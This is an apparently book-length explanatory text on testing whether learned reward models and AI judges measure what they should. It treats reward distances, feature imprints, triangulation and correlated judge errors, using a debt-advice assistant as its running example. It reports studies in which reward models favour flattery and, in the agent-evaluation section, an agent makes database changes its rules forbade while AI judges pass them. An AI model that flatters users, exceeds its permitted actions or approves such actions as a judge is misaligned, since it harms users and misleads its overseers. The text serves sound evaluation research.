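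*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam et al., 2026) proposes using the matrix to evaluate language models, with rewording, translation and longer conversations as the different methods. The paper offers a scheme for classifying existing measures and does not test reward models. The scheme lists five ways to measure how unstable a model's answers are but only one way to measure the range of views they cover, so checking the latter for convergence would require another method.

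### EPIC: comparing two rewards directly

The company will sometimes want to compare two learned objectives, such as one trained on former debtors' choices and one trained on students' choices. A plain correlation can mislead, because two reward functions can give very different numbers and still lead to the same behaviour.

Suppose that each month a person is either in debt or clear. Reward A gives 1 point for every month that ends clear. Reward B gives 10 points for clearing the debt, takes away 10 for falling back into it, and gives nothing in other months. With a discount factor of 0.9, B equals A plus a shaping term of the kind Jenner and Gleave used to simplify rewards, where the potential Φ is 10 for being clear and 0 for being in debt. The best behaviour is the same under both rewards, but their correlation over the four kinds of month is only 0.71.

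EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, is the distance that Gleave and colleagues devised to deal with this. It removes the shaping before it correlates the rewards. Write R(s, s′) for the reward for moving from state s to state s′, m(s) for the average reward over all moves out of s, and M for the average over all moves. The adjusted reward is

R(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM,

where γ is the discount factor. (In the full version, rewards can also depend on the action, and the averages run over actions too.) If shaping raises the reward for reaching a state, it lowers the rewards for leaving that state by a corresponding amount, so the averages cancel it. Under reward B, moves out of debt average 5, moves out of the clear state average −5, and all moves together average 0. The adjusted reward for clearing the debt is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. The same calculation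 for every kind of month gives:

| Month | Reward A | Reward B | A adjusted | B adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in debt | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Clears the debt | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Falls back into debt | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Stays clear | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The next step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards and turn it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

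The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 0.71 for a correlation of 0, and 1 for a correlation of −1. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every reward doesn't change the distance. The distance between rewards A and B is 0 after the adjustment and would have been 0.38 without it.

The debt company's case is simpler because its reward model scores one complete answer to each question. Before correlating two reward models, the company only has to subtract each question's average score from the scores of its answers, which removes any constant added to all of them.

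Gleave and colleagues also prove that a policy optimal for one reward falls short of the best policy for another by at most a multiple of the distance between the rewards, as long as the moves used to compute that distance include those both policies will make. This holds even in untested environments. But the multiple can be huge. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is at least 1,600 times a measure of the size of the rewards. The bound therefore guarantees that the shortfall disappears as the distance approaches zero, but it is too loose to be of much use at a distance of 0.1.

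### DARD: leaving out impossible moves

EPIC averages over all combinations of states, including moves that can't happen. For a household robot, that could mean computing the reward for jumping instantly from one side of a room to the other. A learned reward has had no such examples in training, so its values for these moves may be arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces a variant called DARD, for Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance. DARD uses a model of how the environment works to predict which states can follow which, and averages only over moves that are possible or nearly so.

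EPIC, a measure of distance between reward functions, can rate two rewards as far apart even when they differ only on impossible moves. "Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" shows this by replacing a true reward's values on impossible moves with random noise. Agents trained on the noisy reward did as well as agents trained on the true one, since no agent can make an impossible move. In a simulation with bouncing balls, EPIC put the distance between the two rewards at 0.64, while the paper's own measure, DARD, put it at 0.

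They found a similar problem with rewards learned from data. These are the results for two learned rewards in a simulated robot-arm task, with the distances measured on random movements:

| How the reward was learned | EPIC distance from true reward | DARD distance from true reward | Score of an agent trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| From simulated comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

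An agent trained on the true reward scored 82.4. EPIC ranked the much worse reward as slightly closer to the true reward. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, but the difference between 0.050 and 0.064 gives little indication of a drop in score from 82 to 33.

One drawback of DARD is that it assumes the environment will work the same way when people use the system. If a new kind of loan comes onto the market, for example, some moves that were impossible will become possible, and DARD won't have compared their rewards. EPIC includes impossible moves to allow for such changes. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD is sensitive to noise where neighbouring moves all earn nearly the same reward, as in tasks with very short time steps.

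In all these tests, the researchers knew the true reward. The debt company would measure the distance between two learned rewards, which shows only whether they agree. Gleave and colleagues suggest sorting learned rewards into clusters and argue that larger clusters are more likely to be correct because several methods reached similar results. This argument holds only if the methods tend to make different mistakes. If the company trains three reward models on the votes of the same flattered raters, all three will probably reward flattery, and the distances between them will be very small.

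### Method variance in reward models

Reward models share mistakes, and they also differ in ways unrelated to people's preferences. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied ten leading open models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had each model score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment of a word that a language model handles as one unit, and there were about 128,000 or 256,000 to score, depending on the model. One model gave its highest scores to "love" and similar words, while another from the same developer gave its highest to "freedom".

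To compare the reward models with people, the researchers used a website where visitors had made 1.8 million choices about which of two things they rank higher, drawn from about 7,500 items such as sliced bread and gravity. On these items, the average Kendall correlation between two reward models was 0.55, which means they put about 78 percent of pairs in the same order. The average correlation between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, or about 65 percent of pairs. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, another put "Sports bra" first, and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. People put "Universe" first, but its average rank among the models was 320.

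Two reward models therefore agree with each other more than either does with people, as we would expect if they shared method variance. But the website is not a very good measure of what reward models are meant to capture, because its visitors are self-selected, see pictures, and can answer according to their own taste. Some of the gap between 0.55 and 0.29 probably arises because the website asks a different question.

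The study also found signs of method variance that don't depend on the website. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers allowed for how positive the words were. Some replies, including "depends", scored highly both as the best thing ever and as the worst thing ever. If the scores measured only how well a word answers the question, they should be very different for those two questions.

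A reward model usually starts as a language model, called its base model, which developers then train on human comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much the choice of base model matters. They used word lists from psychology for two broad kinds of value, agency (including "success" and "skills") and communion (including "love" and "friends"). Across 54 versions of a question, reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, both differences reversed. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect.

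These models came from several developers, so differences in training could have contributed to the gap. To rule that out, the researchers trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma base, using the same settings and the same set of about 77,000 comparisons. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then persisted. Before preference training, the two base models had already shown the same difference in the words they were likely to produce. The human choices in the comparisons can't explain the gap, because they were identical for both reward models.

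The difference between the Llama and Gemma models largely disappeared after training on about 100,000 comparisons or more. But in a further experiment, models built on Qwen, a Chinese family of language models, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly from each other after more than 630,000, perhaps because that team's training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities.

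The experiments cover only one-word replies and two kinds of value, so they don't show how much the base model affects scores for a page of debt advice. The debt company can measure this by training its reward model on two different base models with the same comparisons. If one version gives higher scores to answers about self-reliance and the other to answers about asking family for help, the raters didn't cause the difference.

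An AI judge may not provide much independent evidence as the second method either. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) had language models decide whether summaries were supported by the articles they summarised. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed on 89 percent of cases, while human raters agreed with one another on 73 percent. The language models in the test matched the human verdict roughly 70 to 74 percent of the time. If two judges each matched it 72 percent of the time and their mismatches were unrelated, they would agree on only about 60 percent of cases (0.72² + 0.28²). Gehrmann infers that the models rely on similar features. In some of the shared mismatches, both models may have been right and the human rater wrong, but a company can't tell how many without checking them by hand.

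### SEAL: wanted and unwanted features

The company can test separation from flattery more easily if it can see how much each feature of an answer adds to the answer's score. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured this for a reward model trained partly on Anthropic's public collection of 160,800 comparisons about helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4 Turbo labeled every answer for 19 features. Two, helpfulness and harmlessness, were *target features*, which the developers meant the model to learn. The other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were *spoiler features*, which it might learn by accident.

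They then fitted the formula

score = a constant for the pair + Σ (imprint of feature × 1 if the answer has it, 0 if not) + error.

The constant accounts for what the two answers in a pair share, such as the question. The *imprint* is the difference in score between an answer with the feature and one without it, when their other labelled features are the same. In the debt example, an imprint of 0.8 for praise would mean that an answer with praise scores 0.8 points higher than an otherwise similar answer without it.

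Revel and colleagues compared the reward model with an earlier version that had not yet learned from these comparisons:

| Feature | Imprint before | Imprint after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (target) | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Eloquence (spoiler) | 1.40 | 0.81 |

This is fairly good evidence that training moved the score in the intended direction. The earlier model gave harmless answers lower scores than harmful ones, and the later model did the opposite. Eloquence raised the score less in the later model, but still by more than a third as much as harmlessness did.

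An imprint is a statistical association, so it can mislead if eloquent answers also tend to be better in some way that nobody labelled. To test more directly, the researchers had another language model rewrite 1 percent of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with people fell from 74 to 71 percent of pairs. Only changes in how positive an answer sounded had a statistically significant effect, and it was small. When the answer that people had chosen became less positive, the odds that the reward model would newly disagree with them rose by 13 percent.

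Before the rewriting, the reward model gave the higher score to the answer that people rejected in 26 percent of pairs. In 8 percent of all pairs, the earlier version of the reward model agreed with people and the later one didn't. Revel and colleagues also used GPT-4 Turbo's labels to work out which answer it would have preferred. It had no preference in 73 percent of pairs. Among the rest, it agreed with people in 86 percent of the pairs where both versions of the reward model agreed with them, but in only 34 percent of the pairs where both versions disagreed with them.

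So the two AI systems tend to disagree with people on the same pairs, although different developers trained them. The systems may share an idea of "harmless" that differs from people's. But the researchers read some of the pairs and often couldn't tell the answers apart, so many of the human choices may have been close to random. Either way, the debt company should not treat an AI judge's agreement with its reward model as confirming that its raters were wrong.

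The method also depends on the AI labels, some of which changed when the researchers used a different language model. It can only find spoilers that somebody thought to list.

### MRMBench: what a reward model represents

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what a reward model can distinguish before it reduces an answer to a single score. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, which a simple final layer combines into the score. Huo and colleagues removed that layer, kept the rest of the network fixed, and trained a small classifier to predict people's labels from the list. Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

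Training on preferences improved most of these results. On the easier version, with two labels for each quality, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 75.2 percent, and a reward model built on it averaged 79.6 percent. The harmlessness score rose the most, from 80.4 to 90.9 percent, while the verbosity score rose only from 79.1 to 82.2 percent. No reward model ranked high on all six qualities.

Some of the scores may mean very little. On complexity, five of the 16 models in the main results scored exactly 90.9 percent, despite differences in size and base model. The classifier probably gave the most common label every time for these five, which would produce identical scores.

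The larger difficulty for the debt company is that a network can distinguish a quality without rewarding it. It might represent flattery perfectly while its last layer gives flattery no weight, or a negative one. Accuracy on verbosity therefore doesn't show whether long answers get higher scores. SEAL's imprints come closer to showing this because they describe the score itself. MRMBench is more useful for finding a quality that the network can't distinguish and that the score can therefore hardly reward.

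Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models, used each to train a language model, and compared the results. For every quality, a reward model's accuracy correlated at more than 0.8 with how often an AI judge, predicting people's preferences, favoured the trained model on that quality. The ten reward models differed only in the size of their base model and in how many comparisons they had learned from, between 50,000 and 400,000. More data could easily improve every quality at once, so these correlations are weaker convergent evidence than they look. To show that the six measures are distinct, one would also need to find lower correlations between different qualities, such as harmlessness in the reward model and coherence in the trained model.

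### Deciding what counts as enough

Nobody has settled how high a convergent correlation should be, or how low a discriminant one. Austin et al. (2025) complain that researchers often "eyeball" a table of correlations and declare it consistent with their expectations, without having written those expectations down. A company that did this could call a correlation of 0.67 strong and one of 0.57 moderate without comparing either to a prediction made in advance.

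Researchers can also choose comparisons that are too easy to pass. The usefulness score will agree closely with a second survey of the same raters on the same day, and it will be unrelated to how often an answer mentions the weather. Almost any score would pass both tests, including one that measured flattery.

Usefulness and flattery may really be related, as usefulness and warmth are, so some correlation between them may be correct. The matrix doesn't show how strongly the two are truly related, so the company can't tell from the 0.57 alone how much of it is contamination.

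Factor models help with this last problem. They treat each measure as a weighted mixture of the quality it should capture, the method and chance, with the weights chosen to best reproduce the whole table. Marsh et al. propose a related approach that applies Campbell and Fiske's guidelines to latent correlations, which are estimates of how the underlying qualities correlate after the model removes measurement error.

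Suppose the usefulness score contained only usefulness and some quirks of the network. It would then correlate with flattery in the survey only because useful answers tend to be flattering, and the correlation would be 0.67 × 0.47, or 0.32. The actual correlation is 0.57. The quirks can't explain the excess, because they don't affect the survey. Flattery, or something that goes with it, must be raising the usefulness score directly.

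The figures fit if the score, measured in standard deviations, gives usefulness a weight of 0.52 and flattery a weight of 0.32:

correlation with usefulness: 0.52 + 0.32 × 0.47 = 0.67

correlation with flattery: 0.32 + 0.52 × 0.47 = 0.57

The score passed the third rule after the correction, but when two answers are equally useful, the more flattering one still scores higher. The rule doesn't detect this because it compares two correlations. The company might accept this bias if it used the scores only to sort drafts for a counsellor, who could discount the praise.

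The calculation assumes that the survey measures both qualities with only random error. A full factor model can also estimate the survey's method variance, but this usually takes at least three qualities and three methods. The company could add clarity as a quality and counsellors' ratings as a method. It would still have to decide how the model should represent the methods, and that choice can change how much of each correlation is attributed to the qualities and how much to the methods.

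Before measuring anything, the company can also reduce the overlap by asking counsellors to write useful and poor answers, each with and without praise, in equal numbers. Usefulness and flattery would then be unrelated in the sample. With the same weights and a similar spread of ratings, the score would correlate at about 0.57 with usefulness and 0.35 with flattery. The company could no longer attribute the correlation with flattery to useful answers tending to be pleasant.

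Predictions fixed in advance deal with the missing cut-offs. Austin et al. describe how Reynolds and colleagues tested a questionnaire about truthful communication. Before collecting data, experts predicted its correlations with 32 other measures, and 525 people then filled in all of them. Three of the results were:

| Other measure | Predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Openness | 0.10 | 0.00 |
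| Bullshitting | −0.48 | −0.45 |

A test like this is harder to pass by accident than a general expectation that honesty will be related to the score and openness won't. The predictions also allow for qualities that really are related. For example, the debt company's advisers could predict a correlation of 0.2 with flattery and treat both 0.0 and 0.5 as evidence against the score.

Researchers often summarize the match by correlating the predicted figures with the observed ones. This can hide the fault that worries the company. Suppose its advisers predict correlations of 0.7 with usefulness, 0.4 with clarity and 0.1 with flattery, and the company finds 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The two sets correlate perfectly because each observed figure is 0.2 higher than predicted, but the correlation with flattery is three times the predicted value. Austin et al. therefore also check how far each prediction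 was from the observed figure.

Because experts are busy, Austin et al. tried having ChatGPT make the predictions for nine questionnaire scales. Its predictions correlated with the actual results at between 0.86 and 0.96, about as well as the experts' did. It did significantly worse than the experts on only one scale, a measure of patience, with 0.88 against 0.96. Google's Gemini also did worse only on that scale, which was the only one of the nine with no results available online. The models may have partly reproduced the other results from their training data, so the debt company, whose survey would be new, should expect less accurate predictions.

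The company could still choose easy comparisons even if it writes its predictions down. To prevent this, it could ask someone who believes the score measures flattery to choose the rival measures and write some of the test answers. If the score passes tests that this person expected it to fail, the result will be much harder to dismiss.

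## Combining evidence from sources with different errors

A score can pass every test a critic devises and still be wrong if all the tests share a fault. For example, if every test relies on users who have just read an answer, the score could pass them all simply because the answers flatter the users. The debt company therefore needs sources of evidence that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

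*Triangulation* means answering one question with several sources whose likely errors differ. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) sets out minimum conditions for using it to study the causes of disease. Researchers need at least two approaches whose main biases are unrelated. The approaches must address the same question, and researchers should allow for differences in the periods they cover. Researchers should also state the main biases of each approach and, where possible, the direction in which each would push the result. Ideally, some of the biases push in opposite directions.

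Lawlor and colleagues don't count several statistical analyses of the same data as triangulation, because errors in the data affect them all. For the same reason, the debt company gains little by training three reward models on the same votes, especially if all three inherit the biases of one base model. Ten experts who discuss their ratings with each other are also closer to one source than to ten.

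### Four sources for the debt model

Suppose the company wants to know how often people would be better served by answers like B, with its praise and its payday loan, than by answers like A. It could use four sources:

| Source | What the company records | Likely bias | Answer favoured by the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Which answer raters choose on first reading | Flattery and haste | B |
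| Later regret | Whether users wish, three months later, that they had acted differently | Users remember the fees better than the relief, but those in the worst trouble may not reply | Unclear |
| Behaviour | What users do after reading an answer | Applying for a loan takes minutes, while phoning a creditor takes courage | B |
| Interviews | What users tell a debt counsellor they wanted | People say what they think a counsellor will approve of | A |

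If comparisons favour B in 62 percent of cases and interviews favour it in 45 percent, and the company is right about the biases, the true figure is between the two. If the interviews also favoured B, that would be good evidence for B, because their bias should push the result the other way. Agreement between comparisons and behaviour would be less informative, since both are biased towards B. The company should consider the direction of each source's bias when choosing its sources, before collecting any data, as *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends.

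Whether two sources are independent depends on the question. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, give the example of two kinds of brain scan. One tracks blood oxygen and the other tracks tiny electric currents, so they are fairly independent evidence of which part of the brain is active. They are not independent evidence of what the person is thinking, because both rely on the same assumptions about what each part of the brain does. Similarly, comparisons and interviews may be independent evidence of whether users liked an answer. But if raters and interviewees saw the same wrong estimate of a loan's cost, the two methods are not independent evidence of which answer people would choose if they knew the real cost.

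Researchers can also use experiments to look for shared errors. The company could add a sentence of praise to a random half of its answers, without changing the advice, and check which sources give more favourable results for that half. If both the comparisons and the regret survey do, flattery affects both.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose the company thinks its score is equally likely to be valid or invalid. It runs three tests, and a valid score has an 80 percent chance of passing each one, while an invalid score has a 40 percent chance. Each pass is therefore twice as likely if the score is valid. If the tests are independent, the company can multiply:

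1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

Three passes turn even odds into 8 to 1, or a probability of 89 percent. But if all three tests depend on the same thing, so that they always pass or fail together, the second and third add nothing, and the odds stay at 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

The odds can be even lower. Suppose that an invalid score passes either all three tests or none, depending on whether flattery helps it, while a valid score can fail each test independently by chance. A valid score then passes all three only 51 percent of the time (0.8³), and an invalid one does so 40 percent of the time. The odds after three passes are only about 1.3 to 1, which is weaker evidence than the 2 to 1 from a single pass.

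Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, say that the likelihood ratios of separate results can be multiplied only if the results are independent of one another both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. They show that relying on different equipment and theories doesn't guarantee this. In one of their examples, half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla. Of those suspects, 60 percent have blond hair and 60 percent have type A blood, compared with 40 percent for each trait among the other suspects. Either trait alone makes it more likely that the murderer came from La Jolla. But only 20 percent of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40 percent of the others, so a murderer with both probably came from somewhere else.

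When several sources of evidence agree on a wrong conclusion, the cause is usually a step they all depend on. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using both light and electron microscopes saw what they believed was a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. Most scientists now think the sample preparation produced it. But a conclusion can be true even when all the evidence for it shares a step. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues used six kinds of evidence to argue that DNA carries heredity in bacteria. Critics objected that all six relied on one purified sample, which could have contained up to 5 percent undetected protein. The objection was reasonable, but Avery turned out to be right.

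The philosopher Robert Hudson objects more broadly that agreement between unreliable methods proves nothing. Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that this is false if reliability comes in degrees. For example, suppose three independent sources each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. When all three agree, they are right 77 percent of the time (0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³)). Hudson's objection does hold for sources that are no better than a coin toss.

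Variety is still not a safe substitute for independence. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier examine the common belief that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. They find so many exceptions that they consider this belief a rule of thumb at best.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

If several judges make independent mistakes, the company can estimate how accurate each one is without knowing any of the correct judgments. Suppose three judges mark each of many answers as useful or not useful. Suppose also that half the answers are useful, and that each judge is as likely to be wrong about a useful answer as about a useless one. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the three judges' probabilities of being right.

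Judges 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong. Take the share of answers on which they agree and subtract the share on which they disagree. If their mistakes are independent, this agreement score is

s₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The same holds for the other pairs. Multiplying the two scores that involve judge 1 and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves only judge 1's accuracy:

(2p₁ − 1)² = s₁₂ × s₁₃ / s₂₃.

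Suppose the scores are 0.48 for judges 1 and 2, 0.42 for judges 1 and 3, and 0.56 for judges 2 and 3. Then (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.42 / 0.56 = 0.36, so 2p₁ − 1 = 0.6 and p₁ = 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.90 for judge 2 and 0.85 for judge 3.

The square root could also be negative, which would make the accuracies 0.20, 0.10 and 0.15. Three good judges and three who are usually wrong produce the same pattern of agreement, just as a rational debtor and a perfectly anti-rational one make the same payments. The company therefore has to assume its judges are better than chance.

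*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a more general method for medical records, in which several observers may record different things about the same patient. The method allows more than two categories and lets each observer make some kinds of error more often than others. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each observer's error rates from that guess. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

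When error rates are unequal, three judges are just enough. Three yes-or-no judges can produce eight patterns of answers, and the frequencies must add up to 1, so the company observes seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: two error rates for each judge and the share of answers that are useful. With two judges, the company would observe only three independent numbers and have five unknowns.

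*Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate the accuracy of just two medical tests without knowing who has the disease, by using both tests on two populations in which the disease is not equally common. This gives six numbers from which to estimate six unknowns. The debt company could have two judges rate answers from its old and new assistants, if one assistant gives useful answers more often. The method assumes that each judge is equally accurate on both assistants' answers, which may not be true if the new assistant flatters more.

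All these calculations go wrong if the judges share errors. Suppose judges 1 and 2 both like flattery, so they are both wrong about 6.5 percent of the answers instead of the 2 percent we would expect from independent mistakes. Their individual accuracies haven't changed, but their agreement score rises from 0.48 to 0.66. The estimates become:

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate if mistakes are independent | Estimate if judges 1 and 2 share errors |
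|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Judge 3, who isn't swayed by flattery, now looks like the least accurate of the three. If the company gave more weight to the judges who seemed more accurate, it would increase the effect of flattery.

AI judges share errors to a large degree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models on about 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be worth as much:

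9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the formula never gives more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that language models share training data and often belong to the same family, so their errors may not fit the assumptions behind the classical methods.

Shared errors also distort the scores that AI judges give to other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. It also reports that judges underrate more accurate models.

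One remedy is to include the dependence in the calculation, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proposes. But with three judges, there are already as many unknowns as numbers to solve for them, so the company would need more judges, further assumptions or some known answers. A more cautious approach, described in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), is to find every combination of accuracies and shared errors that is logically consistent with the judges' answers, and rule out the rest. For example, if two judges disagree on 30 percent of yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong each time, so they can't both be more than 85 percent accurate.

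### A comparison of evaluators for AI agents

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how badly these assumptions can fail in practice. Im recorded 2,160 conversations from a benchmark in which an agent deals with simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The agent can change records in a database, but the company's rules sometimes require it to refuse a request. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the rules didn't allow anyone to cancel, and the agent politely cancelled it.

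Im compared four evaluators. The benchmark's own scoring checks the database against the correct final state, which a company normally wouldn't know. An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the agent's actions, and a second version of the judge also reads the rules. The fourth evaluator is a program that checks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred. Im and one other person labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the evaluators' verdicts, and found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change.

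| Evaluator | Agreement with people's overall verdict | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's scoring | 77% | 0 |
| AI judge | 50% | 11 |
| AI judge with the rules | 52% | 11 |
| Simple program | 66% | 0 |

When the AI judge rated the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2 percent of conversations. It wrongly passed the agent's handling of the task in about 40 percent of conversations and wrongly failed it in about 2 percent. A second rating would be nearly useless because it almost always repeats the mistakes of the first.

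The simple program agreed with the benchmark's scoring on 76.1 percent of conversations and with the AI judge on 78.2 percent. The three agreement scores are therefore 0.124, 0.522 and 0.564. With these scores, the three-judge formula gives the simple program an accuracy of 127 percent, which is impossible. It also gives the AI judge a slightly higher accuracy (68 percent) than the benchmark's scoring (67 percent), although the benchmark's scoring agreed with people far more often.

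One reason is that the AI judge and the simple program tend to miss the same kind of error. When the agent is supposed to change a record but changes it wrongly, the program passes the conversation because a change was expected and one took place. The AI judge usually passes it too. In 23 percent of conversations, the benchmark's scoring was the only one of the three to find a fault, so a majority vote would have overruled it.

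The impossible figure at least shows that something is wrong. In the earlier example with shared flattery, every estimate looked plausible.

A stronger AI judge did better, but not simply because it had more information. Without the rules, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the rules, it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered entirely correct.

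The human labels also have limits. The two labellers worked for the same organisation, and they often disagreed about whether the agent had followed the rules, even after meeting to agree on the criteria. On that question, none of the four evaluators matched their final labels more often than a rule that always answers "yes". The evidence about forbidden changes is firmer because the database shows whether a change occurred, but 11 cases are too few to estimate precisely how often a judge misses such changes.

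The nearest equivalent for the debt company would be an assistant that can submit loan applications. A judge that reads only the conversation could easily approve a friendly exchange in which the assistant applied for a loan the user had ruled out. Checking each application against the user's written instructions would catch this without an AI judge, but it wouldn't show whether a permitted loan was good advice.

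### When the sources conflict

Triangulation is easiest to defend when the sources agree, but Stegenga (2009) argues in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* that they usually don't. Sometimes one source contradicts another, and sometimes their results are so different in kind that it isn't clear whether they conflict. The debt company might find that 62 percent of raters prefer B, that people who took loans paid 60 dollars more on average, and that several interviewees were ashamed to phone their creditors. The company has to decide what each result implies about usefulness before it can combine them.

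Stegenga uses influenza as an example. Clinicians mostly believed that it spreads by contact and large droplets, because outbreaks didn't show the scattered pattern typical of airborne diseases. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could travel through the air, citing animal experiments, mathematical models and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane. Health authorities had to choose between cheap surgical masks and expensive fitted ones. British guidelines cited the "balance of evidence" without explaining how the evidence had been weighed. Stegenga concludes that appealing to many kinds of evidence in such cases is "worse than useless", because having many kinds caused the problem.

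Kuorikoski and Marchionni answer that evidence against a claim can lower its probability in the same way that supporting evidence raises it. The difficulty is deciding how much weight each source deserves, which they agree researchers rarely know exactly. They conclude that nobody should be more confident in the combined result than in the weights. If there is no reasonable way to assign weights, researchers should suspend judgment.

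The weight given to each test can change the conclusion. Suppose the company starts with even odds that its score is valid, and the score passes two independent tests, each of which doubles the odds, but fails a third. If a valid score is half as likely as an invalid one to fail the third test, the odds become 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1 in favour of the score. If a valid score is only a tenth as likely to fail it, the odds become 2 × 2 × 0.1, or 5 to 2 against. A company that can't tell whether a half or a tenth is more accurate doesn't know whether the evidence supports its score. It could still use the score to sort drafts for a counsellor, but not to train an assistant.

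The company should also check whether the sources estimate the same quantity. Lawlor and colleagues examine three kinds of study on blood pressure and heart disease. All three found that lower blood pressure reduces the risk, but the effect was smallest in drug trials, larger in studies that followed people over time, and largest in a genetic study. The likely biases would have exaggerated the effect in the trials and follow-up studies, so they couldn't explain this order. The length of exposure could explain it, because the trials lasted 4.6 years on average and the follow-up studies 13.2 years, while genes affect blood pressure for life. After allowing for this, Lawlor and colleagues found the results broadly consistent.

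Raters who choose B at first reading and users who regret it three months later may likewise both be reporting accurately. The company defines usefulness as what people would choose after a day, so neither source measures it directly. The company could ask some users again after a day, a month and three months to see when their opinions change. Without such a check, it could dismiss any unwelcome result by saying that the sources measured different things.

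Stegenga is right that triangulation doesn't provide a general rule for settling conflicts. But researchers can still use a conflict to decide what to investigate next, provided they wrote down the likely biases beforehand. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (Hey, 2015) replies to Stegenga by defending agreement between methods as an aim of research, even when the present evidence conflicts. On this view, if the debt company's comparisons and regret survey conflict, it should find out why instead of averaging the two.

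### Looking for the largest disagreements

Disagreement can also show which answers are most worth checking by hand. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, compare reward models on the pairs of answers about which they disagree most. They first rescale each reward model's scores so that its lowest is 0 and its highest is 1. For each pair of answers, they then calculate

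discrepancy = | (score of B − score of A in model 1) − (score of B − score of A in model 2) |.

Suppose the first reward model gives answer A 0.3 and answer B 0.8, and the second gives A 0.7 and B 0.4. B's score minus A's is 0.5 for the first model and −0.3 for the second, so the discrepancy is 0.8. A judge then reads both answers and decides which is better. If only one reward model agrees with the judge, that model wins the comparison. The researchers combine the wins into an overall ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula.

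The researchers tested ten reward models on 1,000 questions with five answers each, giving 10,000 possible pairs of answers. They took the ten largest disagreements for each pair of reward models, so the judge had to read only 450 pairs of answers. The rankings were similar when they repeated the test with new samples of questions and answers, whereas choosing pairs at random gave much less stable results.

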